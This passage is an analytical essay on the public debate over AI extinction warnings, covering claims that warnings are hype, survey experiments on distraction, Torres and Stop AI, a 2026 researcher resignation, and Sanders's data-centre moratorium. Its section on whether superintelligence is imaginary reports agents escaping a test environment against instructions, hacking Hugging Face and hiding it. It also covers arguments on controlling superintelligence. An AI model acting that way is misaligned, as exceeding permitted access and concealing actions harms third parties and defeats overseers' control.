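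For recent years, the critics' evidence that warnings help the industry is mostly timing. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI regularly warn about AI while raising capital at historic levels. Serazio points out that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment came after the 2023 letter. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers it a simpler explanation that the release of ChatGPT made people want to invest in AI, and that this investment led to rapid development, which made more people worry about extinction.

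Investors also kept spending heavily on AI when extinction warnings were less prominent, so public alarm was not necessary to keep them interested. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* said that people had moved on from the alarm that followed ChatGPT to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. The earlier alarm may still have contributed to investment, because an impression of enormous power could outlast the headlines that created it.

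Cory Doctorow, a strong critic of the AI industry, thinks investors hear a different pitch. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he says the companies promise an AI that can do your job, so that your boss can fire you, keep half of your salary and pay the other half to the AI company. An investor who believes this needs to know whether the system can replace workers such as accountants. The chance that it will later cause human extinction doesn't make the investment more attractive and might reasonably lower the price.

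AI companies do not seem to use extinction as a theme in their own advertisements. Serazio studied more than seventy commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. He describes spots in which AI organises a book club or writes a child's fan letter. The commercials are aimed at the public, and executives may talk differently to investors or generals. But if fear sold AI as well as the charge implies, companies would probably use it more in their advertising.

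Warnings can also harm an AI company. Fortune (2026) reports that the alarm of September 2026 brought a faster response from both American parties than any of four earlier episodes, with Senator Ted Cruz calling the risk "scary as hell" within about two days. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, treats that month's reports as a reason to regulate aggressively. Newport, who does not believe in superintelligence, used the insiders' own words against their employer in the post *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the question had reached investors as well as lawmakers, but does not indicate whether it made them more or less willing to invest.

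Talking about regulation doesn't commit anyone to it, and a frightened senator might respond as Landau-Taylor predicts, by funding a military version of the technology. A convincing test of the claim that warnings bring the industry money would need to separate their effect from that of new products released around the same time. Without such a test, the claim is well supported for a few founders and early investors but much weaker for the industry's present income.

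### Whether warnings distract from present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim more directly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports their three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They cite an article by Hanna and Bender as a source of the claim.

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate problems, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

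Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI was capable of causing an outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how great its impact would be if it happened. The effects of reading the existential headlines are shown below, with a dash where the article reports no such result.

| What participants rated | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
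|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 (p < 0.01) | – | +0.25 (p = 0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | – | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

These p-values are the adjusted ones. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without adjustment some would probably have looked significant by chance. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

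Only one result in the table suggests that extinction warnings distract people from immediate harms. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would have less impact, though the result narrowly missed significance. It did not recur in Study 3, which had more participants. Half of the people in Study 2 were British, while everyone in Study 3 was American, and participants in Study 3 rated every statement, while those in Study 2 rated one of each kind. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that Study 3 could have missed a fall of about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, but probably not one of 0.42.

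The participants were also more worried about the present than the future to begin with. They rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and thought the immediate harms more likely, though they expected the two kinds to have about the same impact. It is therefore hard to argue that Yudkowsky had made the public forget about misinformation or lost jobs, at least by the first half of 2024, when Hoes and Gilardi ran the surveys. But the warnings of September 2026 reached far more people, and weeks of news coverage may affect people differently from a few headlines in a survey.

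Hoes told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of" attention to present problems. People can worry about both, but a parliamentary committee with ten days for hearings, a newspaper with one technology reporter, or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. A survey of the public doesn't measure those choices or investment.

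*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, draws the same limit. It accepts the experiments as evidence that extinction warnings don't distract individuals, but leaves open whether they affect institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) alleges this institutional kind of distraction, accusing the industry of using the apocalypse to misdirect opposition and regulation.

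That criticism applies more to some halt advocates than to others. If PauseAI succeeds with its narrow focus on catastrophic risk, some legislators will probably spend time on extinction that they could have spent on surveillance. Stop AI's proposal covers both issues, so a legislator who took up all of it would have to deal with surveillance too.

The experiments also bear on the claim that warnings make AI look powerful. People who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, a small effect in the direction Serazio would predict. But they were rating AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe, and were not asked whether they would buy a subscription or shares. Study 2 also measured AI's perceived power in general, though the article's main text concentrates on distraction and doesn't report that result.

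### Whether superintelligence is imaginary

Most people who call the warnings hype also think they are baseless. Bender and Hanna call the evidence for the doomers' scenarios thin or even nonexistent, and Gebru told Duran that "magical machine gods don't exist". In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article on the website of the British campaign Pull The Plug, Jones (2026) says there is no evidence of AI that repeatedly improves itself. On this view, the warnings falsely advertise a power that the product will never have.

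Seymour gives the most detailed argument. The usual story of an AI catastrophe depends on a system that protects its own goal by hiding its plans until nobody can switch it off. Seymour replies that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat and is a fixed function that runs when someone uses it. Researchers may find it convenient to describe its regular behaviour as pursuing a goal, but he thinks they are wrong to treat that description as a cause that could produce further goals, such as survival.

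Safety depends on whether a system keeps choosing actions that lead to a result and finds new ones when something gets in its way. A chess program does this without wanting to win. Seymour may be right that a language model wants nothing either, but the fixed function in his argument is only one part of the machine that people are worried about. Companies now run models as agents, inside software that lets them keep notes, use tools and continue for many steps.

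Phillips describes how, in 2026, a large swarm of OpenAI agents escaped the closed environment where OpenAI was testing them. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another and had explicit instructions not to use the web. Instead, they reached the open internet, worked together to hack the AI development platform Hugging Face, and tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic and Meta then admitted that some of their models had also escaped containment and reached outside networks during tests.

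Bender and colleagues recommend Eryk Salvaggio's article "Models Don't Go Rogue" as an answer to the idea that OpenAI's models "escaped containment" in this incident. They have a point about the verb, since "escape" suggests a desire to be free. But the intrusion at Hugging Face happened, whichever verb one prefers. Phillips reports that Bender and Hanna regard AI as nothing more than elaborate autocomplete. That description is a poor guide to what these systems can do, because it gives no reason to expect a group of programs to coordinate an attack against instructions.

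The incident shows that AI can act powerfully and against instructions in a field where mistakes can do serious damage. It does not show that superintelligence is close, because breaking into computers is one skill and superintelligence would mean exceeding people at nearly everything. Officials with no AI product to sell are also concerned. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has warned of a systemic risk to banks' infrastructure. Phillips adds that the British government's AI Security Institute has turned from ethical concerns to cyberwarfare and catastrophic risks.

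Phillips thinks the critics have misunderstood the story of the boy who cried wolf. The wolves were real despite the boy's false alarms, and the villagers suffered because they stopped checking. Phillips also says that people need not find extinction especially plausible to conclude that advanced AI is more dangerous than the critics think.

Self-improvement is a matter of degree, which makes the dispute over the evidence for it harder to settle. An AI that writes some of the code for its successor contributes to the process, even if people still choose the experiments and buy the chips. The New Republic quotes a bolder forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who thinks that by the end of 2028 an AI system will more likely than not be able to build a better version of itself entirely on its own. Critics who accuse the industry of hype would point out that Clark's company has an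 interest in people believing this. That interest doesn't make the forecast false, but it is a reason to look for other evidence.

### What remains of the charge if the danger is real

Serazio's argument would still work if superintelligence were possible and the companies were on their way to it, because an accurate warning can also sell a product. If a manufacturer says that its painkiller is strong enough to kill, some doctors will be impressed by the strength. But nobody would call the statement hype, and few would ask the manufacturer's opponents to stop repeating it. If the warnings about AI are also accurate, the money they bring the industry would be an unfortunate side effect of telling the truth.

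The harms that concern the critics would also remain. Branko Marcetic writes in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that overstating what AI can do has encouraged armies and health services to use it before it is ready, and has made people unfamiliar with the technology more likely to accept its mistakes. A model that can break into a well-defended network may still invent a drug dose, and someone who warned only about its hacking ability could leave a hospital manager too confident in the doses it gives. If the danger of extinction is real, however, a committee that spends hours on it is not wasting them, and the argument is about how the committee should divide its time.

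The blame claim holds up best because it does not depend on the premise. In a *Wired* interview, in a passage that Dave Moskovitz (2026) posted on Mastodon, Gebru asked, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" She says that when a bridge falls, people ask who built it so badly, not whether it was ethical or sentient. The same question applies to the agents that hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI trained them, chose the test and built the environment that failed to hold them, and its responsibility is more serious the more dangerous they are.

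Halt advocates mostly agree with her about this. Evitable accuses the people racing to build AI of recklessness, and the treaty MIRI wants would restrict what people may build. Their language can still work against them when it leaves out the company, as in "AI could kill everyone." A campaigner could instead say "OpenAI may build something that kills everyone," which is longer but loses nothing else.

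Company leaders have a clearer interest in shifting the blame. Gebru says in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that Musk, Altman and Amodei market their systems as "superintelligent" while lobbying for self-regulation, so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. She calls the result regulatory capture, where an industry controls the rules meant to control it. Two days before the interview, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies signed voluntary safety standards at the White House (Goodman, 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*). The standards let the companies acknowledge the danger while they continued building.

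A halt would force AI companies to stop building AGI. Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that the companies' chief executives are scared of what they are about to build and would like something to defuse the race, but generally don't believe that anything can. If he is right, they are unlikely to campaign for a halt, even if they sincerely fear extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* cites agreements at OpenAI that suggest the company tries to restrict discussion of all harms, including existential ones. OpenAI would have no reason to do that if it regarded every warning as free publicity.

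Critics can judge campaigns by how much they would cost the industry, which separates a halt from a voluntary standard. The limits on training runs and chips in MIRI's draft treaty would hurt the companies even if superintelligence is a fantasy, as Newport believes, because they would restrict data centres that already exist. Newport also points out that slowing OpenAI and Anthropic would leave untouched much of the AI that is unrelated to large language models, such as systems that study proteins. A ban that applied only to "superintelligence", with no limit on the steps towards it, would be much easier for the companies to accept because they could keep selling all their current products. If the critics are right that superintelligence will never exist, such a ban would never stop a product, and it would promote the companies' existing products as steps towards superintelligence.

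## Torres, Stop AI and the question of converts

By late 2025 Torres had endorsed Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban on AGI, in the same article where Torres called Yudkowsky and Soares "no friends of humanity". Stop AI's first reason for the ban is the risk of human extinction, which is also the AI safety movement's main concern, so Torres does not reject everyone who warns of extinction. It is less clear how Torres would treat a former member of the movement who now wants AGI stopped, although Torres is a former member too.

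### Torres's support for Stop AI

Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, split from PauseAI after the dispute over breaking the law in protests. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman, "I kicked them out" (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026).

Stop AI's proposal cites research finding that peaceful movements usually succeed in overthrowing tyrannical governments once 3.5 per cent of the population takes part. The group wants to reach that share in the United States first and then help people in China and Russia do the same. But the research is about overthrowing governments, whereas a permanent ban would need a working government to enforce it. Stop AI also argues that a small group could stop AGI "very easily" by repeatedly barricading the entrances of AI companies and data centres.

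Stop AI has tried the second approach on a small scale. In February 2025, police arrested three protesters, including Reichstadter, for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. That September, Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. Stop AI's quarrels with the safety movement went beyond effective altruists and Yudkowsky. Transformer also describes a protester shouting at an event with Yoshua Bengio, who signed FLI's statement against superintelligence six months later.

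Torres appeared on the first episode of Stop AI's podcast, posted a photograph of themselves in a "Stop AI" T-shirt, and for a time displayed the stop-sign emoji that the group's supporters use on X. Torres's clearest endorsement was in the Truthdig review of 17 October 2025, which called for a permanent ban on all efforts to build superintelligence, "as groups like Stop AI have vociferously argued". The T-shirt and emoji show sympathy with the group and the review shows agreement with its demand, but none of this shows that Torres helped run Stop AI or approved of blocking doors.

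### The incident of November 2025

Five weeks after the review, Stop AI announced that it had expelled Kirchner. The Effective Altruism Forum reproduced the group's statement and a WIRED report. Stop AI said that Kirchner had assaulted another member who refused to give him access to the group's money, and that he had made remarks renouncing nonviolence. The member feared that Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees. Stop AI said it had kept him from getting the money, told the police, and warned the companies' security staff.

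On the morning of Friday 21 November, Stop AI members found Kirchner's home unlocked and Kirchner gone. A few hours earlier he had posted that he was no longer part of the group. According to a press release quoted in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, he was due at the San Francisco courthouse at eight o'clock for a press conference with Reichstadter and a third defendant, Wynd Kaufmyn, before their trial for blocking OpenAI's doors. Shortly before eleven, police received a call alleging that he had made threats near OpenAI's offices, and the company told its staff to stay inside. A member of its security team said there was no sign of an active threat. Kirchner was still missing the following April, when Goldman wrote about the group.

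Torres denounced Kirchner's alleged actions, as Stop AI had. The group had promised in its proposal to condemn any member who turned violent, and it did so quickly. Some readers on the Effective Altruism Forum were critical. One objected that Stop AI had ended its statement with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win" on a day when hundreds of people feared that its co-founder might attack them.

The incident is awkward for Torres, who had warned earlier in 2025 that nobody should be surprised if effective altruists began to talk about "the use of force, military strikes, or targeted killings" to prevent AGI. Torres mostly blamed Yudkowsky's writing. The man accused in November had co-founded a group that heckled effective altruists and that Torres had just praised. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows these groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young and anxious followers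 even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, replied that it is wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups.

One set of allegations cannot settle that disagreement. But if Weiss-Blatt is right, the danger comes from believing that everyone is about to die, which Stop AI believes as firmly as Yudkowsky does. Torres judges people by their hopes for the distant future, which would then be a poor guide to whether a campaigner might hurt someone.

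It is unclear whether Torres supported Stop AI through 2026. Torres had removed the emoji by late November 2025, but Transformer does not report when or why, and people change their display names for many reasons. The group has also changed. In April 2026, after someone tried to firebomb Sam Altman's house, Stop AI condemned the attack, repeated its commitment to nonviolence, and said it had removed both founders in 2025. The suspect had once joined its public forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI said it had answered with a firm yes and that he then stopped posting.

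Five people now lead the group, which still protests outside AI companies. According to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026), Kaufmyn was due to begin a 14-day jail sentence in August after a conviction tied to a protest. The group's leaders had changed by 2026, but supporting it still meant supporting the same demand.

In October 2026, Torres wrote in *Humor and Dread* (2026) that they were in talks with about 15 academics and activists about founding an "anti-TESCREAL institute". One person could support both the institute and Stop AI, since the institute would oppose a worldview and Stop AI opposes a technology.

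### Whether anyone could control a superintelligence

Torres and Stop AI both think that nobody will ever be able to control a superintelligence. In the Truthdig review, Torres takes the argument from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Engineers can test an ordinary program and then leave it alone, but a superintelligence would keep learning and rewriting its own code, so tests of one version would not cover the next. Its makers would need a guarantee that every later version would be as safe as the last. Yampolskiy calls this a "perpetual safety device" and compares it to a perpetual motion machine, which physics rules out.

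The word "perpetual" matters because if each rewrite of the system carries the same risk that people lose control of it, however small, they will almost certainly lose control in the end. Suppose that risk is one in a thousand. The chance that people are still in control is about 37 per cent after a thousand rewrites and less than one in 20,000 after ten thousand.

The conclusion depends on the risk staying the same with every revision. If the risk instead halved each time, starting from one in a thousand, the total over all future revisions would never exceed two in a thousand. This could happen if a system whose goal really was to remain under control used its growing abilities to check its successors more carefully than people could. Torres would presumably answer that nobody knows how to build the first such system or how to tell it from one that is pretending. That is a serious difficulty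 and a reason to think control is very hard, but the argument was meant to show that control is impossible.

The comparison with perpetual motion is also too strong. A perpetual motion machine would break the law of conservation of energy, and no one has established a comparable law against lasting control of AGI. The nearest result in computer science is Rice's theorem, which implies that no single method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave safely. Programmers can still design a particular program so that they can prove things about how it will behave. Today's AI models are not designed that way, since companies train them on data and understand only part of what the models have learned.

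Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the alignment problem "is possible to solve in principle". Torres sees no reason to believe this and says they give no convincing one. Their claim is modest, though. A disease may be curable in principle while every known treatment kills the patient, and this is roughly how Yudkowsky and Soares see alignment today. They and Torres disagree about what people might learn to do in a century or more, and neither side can offer much evidence about that.

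Stop AI's proposal makes a slightly different argument, that no experiment could prove an AGI safe for ever. Someone could accept this and still think that control is possible, because a safe system might exist even if no one could prove it safe. But the group also holds the stronger view that control is impossible. It wants a new American agency to oversee the ban, and says its members "must believe the AI Control Problem is impossible to solve".

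This rule would keep Yudkowsky and Soares out of the agency. It would also prevent officials who longed for superintelligence from accepting weak evidence that it was safe. But if someone did find a reliable method of control, the government would have chosen only experts who did not believe in such a method.

### Why Torres accepts Stop AI and rejects MIRI

Torres, Stop AI and MIRI's leaders agree about what would happen if someone built an uncontrolled superintelligence. They part over what comes afterwards.

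| Question | Torres | Stop AI | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would an uncontrolled superintelligence probably kill everyone? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it close? | No (October 2025) | Perhaps a year or two away | They call the risk of extinction "imminent" |
| Could anyone ever control one? | No | No | Yes, in principle |
| Should people ever build one? | No | No | Yes, once they know how to do it safely |

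Torres disagrees with Stop AI about timing. Torres wrote in October 2025 that nobody was anywhere close to superintelligence, though AI has advanced a great deal since. Stop AI argues that campaigners can recover from expecting AGI too early but not from expecting it too late. Torres can ignore this dispute, since a permanent ban makes as much sense if the technology is fifty years away as if it is two. But if superintelligence is far off, it is harder to justify blocking doors and going to jail now.

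The last two rows of the table explain Torres's choice. Torres objects to the aims of MIRI's leaders, and Stop AI's stated aims are nearly the opposite. The group wants human thought to stay at the forefront of intelligence. In a press release that WIRED quotes, the organiser later accused of making threats said he would find life "not worth living" if AI replaced people in making scientific discoveries. Someone hoping for a posthuman utopia would be unlikely to say that. Stop AI's list of present harms also includes some that have little to do with superintelligence and that AI ethics researchers have long criticised, such as biased decisions on insurance claims.

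Torres also wants the ban to be permanent because, in Torres's view, even a superintelligence that people could control would lead to our species' replacement. Unlike Yampolskiy's argument, this one would still hold if researchers solved alignment. It also affects whom Torres can work with. In the review, Torres agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that efforts to build superintelligence should stop, but says that a shift away from the TESCREAL worldview "must be" integral to the alternative. Tactical allies can leave their final aims out of a shared demand, but Torres includes them, so MIRI could support the ban word for word and still not meet Torres's demand.

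### Torres's own departure

Torres knows from experience that people can leave the TESCREAL movement. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) writes that they were an active member from 2009 to 2019, and that the essay describes what they believed at the time. A 2023 survey ranked Torres the sixth most prolific contributor to the literature on existential risk. They were friends with Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee, when he was a graduate student in North Carolina.

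Torres offers this history as proof of direct knowledge of the community. It is valuable evidence about the movement's older leaders, because Torres read them, met many of them and shared their hopes. It is less useful for understanding people who took up AI safety after 2019, when Torres had left and the field was about to grow far beyond the circle Torres knew. Former members of any movement may also assume that everyone else joined for the same reasons they did.

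Torres left the movement but still thinks that an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably annihilate everyone, much as people destroy ant colonies in the way of a new road. Clara, the imaginary campaigner, likewise kept the movement's prediction of doom after leaving alignment research. If that prediction were enough to make someone a TESCREAList, Torres would be one.

In a post on X included in *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres defines a TESCREAList as "just someone who accepts the Silicon Valley worldview". This definition also implies that a person who stops accepting that worldview is no longer a TESCREAList, even if they keep their job and old friends and apologise for nothing. But other people cannot see this change happen. Torres made it public by criticising longtermism, while most people who quietly lose interest in a posthuman future never write about it.

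Torres has at least been willing to discuss these questions with people who work on AI safety. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse invited Torres onto the AI safety podcast *Consistently Candid*. In *Émile P. Torres and I discuss where we agree and disagree*, Hastings-Woodhouse says they talked about why Torres opposes both the doomers and the accelerationists, and that they agreed on some points about AI safety and disagreed on others.

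### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned in a post that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had drawn about one million.

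Several well-known researchers supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Joe Benton, a safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Anthropic's future co-founder Dario Amodei, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term".

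Critics of the industry responded to the alarm in different ways. Seymour called the risk nonsense but accepted that Coxon was sincere. On 25 September, Marx (2026) argued in *The media has the AI threat all wrong* that generative AI is harming people today and that nobody needs to waste time on "science fictional scenarios". Torres, who shares part of the fear, could not dismiss the scenario so easily and instead wrote about the people spreading the warning. On 23 September, Torres said the publicity appeared to be a "coordinated effort" among TESCREAL people.

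Colleagues who know one another endorsed the warning within days, and some of them may have planned it. But Lichtenberg gives two other explanations for its reach. The first is that Americans had turned against data centres since February, so the public was already angry with AI companies when the warning attacked them. In one recent poll, 64 per cent of respondents said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing. The second is what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can start almost by accident and can spread a true claim as easily as a false one.

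Both explanations allow for coordination, since a few friends could have started the cascade on purpose. But the comparison with earlier resignations is evidence against coordination as the main cause. Leike and Sharma worked in the same small field, and any networks that could publicise Coxon in September 2026 were presumably available to Sharma seven months earlier.

Even if there was coordination, it would not discredit the warning. Campaigns of all kinds arrange publicity, and Stop AI invited reporters to the courthouse steps. Coordination also would not show that Coxon is a TESCREAList in Torres's sense, which depends on what a person believes about the future, not on who reposts them.

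### What it would take to leave

Six weeks later, in *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres complained that journalists "continue to platform people in the TESCREAL movement" and named Bostrom, Kokotajlo, Coxon and Soares. The essay is a guide for reporters, built around seven questions that Torres thinks anyone covering the race to superintelligence should be able to answer from memory. The first two are about what TESCREAL means and what the movement means by "existential risk". Torres wants reporters to know that AI companies warn about a "misaligned" superintelligence but don't mention that an "aligned" one would, in Torres's view, almost certainly end our species too.

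This request is fair when a reporter interviews Soares. MIRI has published his view that people should enhance their own minds before attempting alignment, and viewers who hear him call for a halt would probably want to know that. A reporter would have much less to tell viewers about Coxon. Torres names the four in one sentence, without distinguishing a philosopher who helped create the worldview from an employee who resigned over safety. Torres's best evidence about Coxon is Coxon's hint to Jon Stewart that the public would eventually accept superintelligence. If Torres has understood the hint correctly, Coxon expects superintelligence to become acceptable one day, and perhaps wants it to, but this doesn't show that Coxon wants posthumans to fill the universe.

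Coxon's resignation doesn't settle the matter in his favour either. It is good evidence that he thinks Anthropic is acting dangerously, and it distinguishes him from Hubinger, who agreed with the warning but was still at the company. However, someone who hoped for a posthuman paradise would have an especially strong reason to resign if they thought their employer was about to destroy the chance of it. Such a person would also have had reason to sign the July 2026 letter in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including some of Anthropic's co-founders, asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. A request for slower development fits Torres's account of people buying time for alignment much better than a request for a permanent ban does.

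Hubinger, Benton and Christiano, whom Lichtenberg and Chivers quote defending Coxon, spoke about how likely a catastrophe is, whereas Torres asks what their field would want if it avoided one. Coxon could answer Torres by saying whether he would want people to build a superintelligence that was certain to obey them. If he said no, he would be rejecting the goal that Torres thinks unites the movement, whatever he still believed about the odds of extinction. Soares could not say no without changing his mind, because MIRI has said that never building such systems would be tragic.

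Coxon could also reasonably reply that he has no settled opinion. A person can recognize an imminent danger without having a view on the distant future. Torres's definition requires someone to accept a worldview, so a person who has never thought about posthumans does not meet it. Yet Torres has written that many people in Silicon Valley are transhumanists who don't mention it because they take it for granted. Anyone who believes this will find it hard to treat silence about transhumanism as evidence that a person isn't a transhumanist.

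Torres asked much less of Stop AI. Its founders came from PauseAI, and the group's proposal doesn't address whether its members would welcome genetic enhancement or radically longer lives. Torres still endorsed its demand for a permanent ban, which suggests that making this demand largely answers the question about aims. If so, a researcher who left Anthropic and joined Stop AI would have a better claim to have left the movement than one who left and called for a pause.

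## The dispute over Bernie Sanders and the halt advocates

During 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, went from demanding a halt to new data centres to proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence. His critics on the left think AI companies and halt advocates have misled him. They admire his long record on wages and unions and don't accuse him of wanting a posthuman future, so Torres's grounds for rejecting Yudkowsky don't apply to him. The dispute is mostly about whether people who distrust the safety movement should campaign with it.

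### How Sanders came to extinction risk

Some critics were already uneasy about Sanders in 2025. That October, staff on his Senate committee warned that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million jobs in ten years. In *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*, an article for Bender and Hanna's newsletter, Muldowney (2025) objected that the staff had relied on ChatGPT for their analysis and quoted Amodei, Musk and the consultancy McKinsey but no workers. Muldowney still supported several of the committee's recommendations, including a 32-hour working week and a tax on robots. The article also criticised a newspaper column in which Sanders, after talking to Hinton, wrote that a superintelligent AI might one day control the planet.

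Sanders (2026) described the start of "the most profound technological revolution in world history" in *Artificial Intelligence*, a speech to the Senate on 25 February. That month he also told the Senate that some very knowledgeable people thought superintelligence could threaten the human race. Soon afterwards he met one of them, Yudkowsky.

Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, suggests in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* that Sanders saw a chance for "an alliance of convenience" with Yudkowsky, because both support a moratorium on building data centres. Scherer is guessing at Sanders's reasoning and does not recommend the alliance. He calls Yudkowsky a "doom-monger" and reminds readers of Thiel's money. But he is more worried that even politicians who distrust the technology industry have accepted its story that AI is about to transform everything.

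In March Sanders released a video in which he spent nine minutes questioning Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, about privacy and democracy. Gebru called privacy a real problem but wrote that "at this point, Bernie's job seems to be lobbying for Anthropic". Her remark has some basis, because the video presented a commercial product as an expert witness and gave Anthropic valuable publicity. It is much less fair as a description of Sanders's work in the Senate, since he introduced a bill the same month that would have stopped the industry from building the data centres it depends on.

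### A moratorium with several reasons behind it

In December 2025, Sanders became the first member of Congress to demand a moratorium on new AI data centres, as Marx (2026) recounts in *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI*. The following March, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI.

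Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill addresses a wide range of dangers. According to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, a *Guardian* report that Sanders's office republished, the new laws would have to limit environmental damage, keep utility bills down, prevent job losses and share the companies' wealth with the public. The bill also mentions "the future of humanity", in a passage quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, and would restrict chip exports to countries without laws against existential risks.

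The two sponsors gave different reasons for the bill. Sanders talked about extinction at length when they announced it. Ocasio-Cortez did not, as Shakeel Hashim points out in Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. She used the word "existential" about immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs.

Marx rejects nearly everything Sanders says about AI's power and prefers Ocasio-Cortez's approach, because she has listened to victims of deepfakes and warned about chatbots' effects on mental health. But Marx also calls a moratorium on data centres "essential", and Yudkowsky wants one too. They didn't have to agree on the reasons, or even speak to each other, to support the same measure. Yudkowsky wants it because he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, and Marx because data centres raise power bills and strain water supplies.

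This is the best evidence that halt advocates and their critics can share a demand. Data centres are a good target for one because nobody disputes that they exist or that they use a great deal of electricity. There is also a large public to recruit from, since Marx cites polling in which more than 70 per cent of Americans opposed building data centres near their communities. Most of these people have probably never heard of longtermism.

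Hashim doubts that such a coalition would do much for AI safety. He thinks the bill has almost no chance of becoming law, never defines "safe", and does not explain how the United States would reach an international treaty. He also expects the movement's older concerns to lose out, because environmental groups and unions have larger constituencies. Bender and Hanna fear roughly the reverse, that talk of extinction will push workers' concerns aside.

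### The panel with Tegmark and Krueger

On 29 April Sanders held a public discussion at the Capitol about AI's threat to humanity. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) reports that Tegmark and Krueger joined him, as did two Chinese experts, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, who appeared online. Tegmark put the risk of unregulated AI causing civilisation to collapse at well over 20 per cent. To explain why, he suggested going to the Washington zoo and asking whether the smartest species was in the cages. Krueger thought superintelligence might be two or perhaps five years away, and said he would be surprised if it took twenty.

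The panel, titled "The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation", also covered present harms, and its members had different views on superintelligence. Tegmark described meeting Megan Garcia, whose son killed himself after long exchanges with a chatbot. Zeng said current systems were already dangerous because people overestimate how much the systems understand, which is close to what Bender and Hanna have argued for years. Zeng hoped that a superintelligence could become "super altruistic" and live alongside people and animals, while Krueger thought it would most likely drive us extinct.

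Krueger published his own account, *On today's panel with Bernie Sanders*, the same day. He hoped that Sanders's stand would influence "the parts of the left-wing that still think AI is all hype". He recalled arguing with Bengio about extinction for years and almost giving up before Bengio changed his mind. When Krueger asked what would have persuaded him sooner, Bengio said talking to him more. Krueger ended by urging people to put their differences aside and cooperate now.

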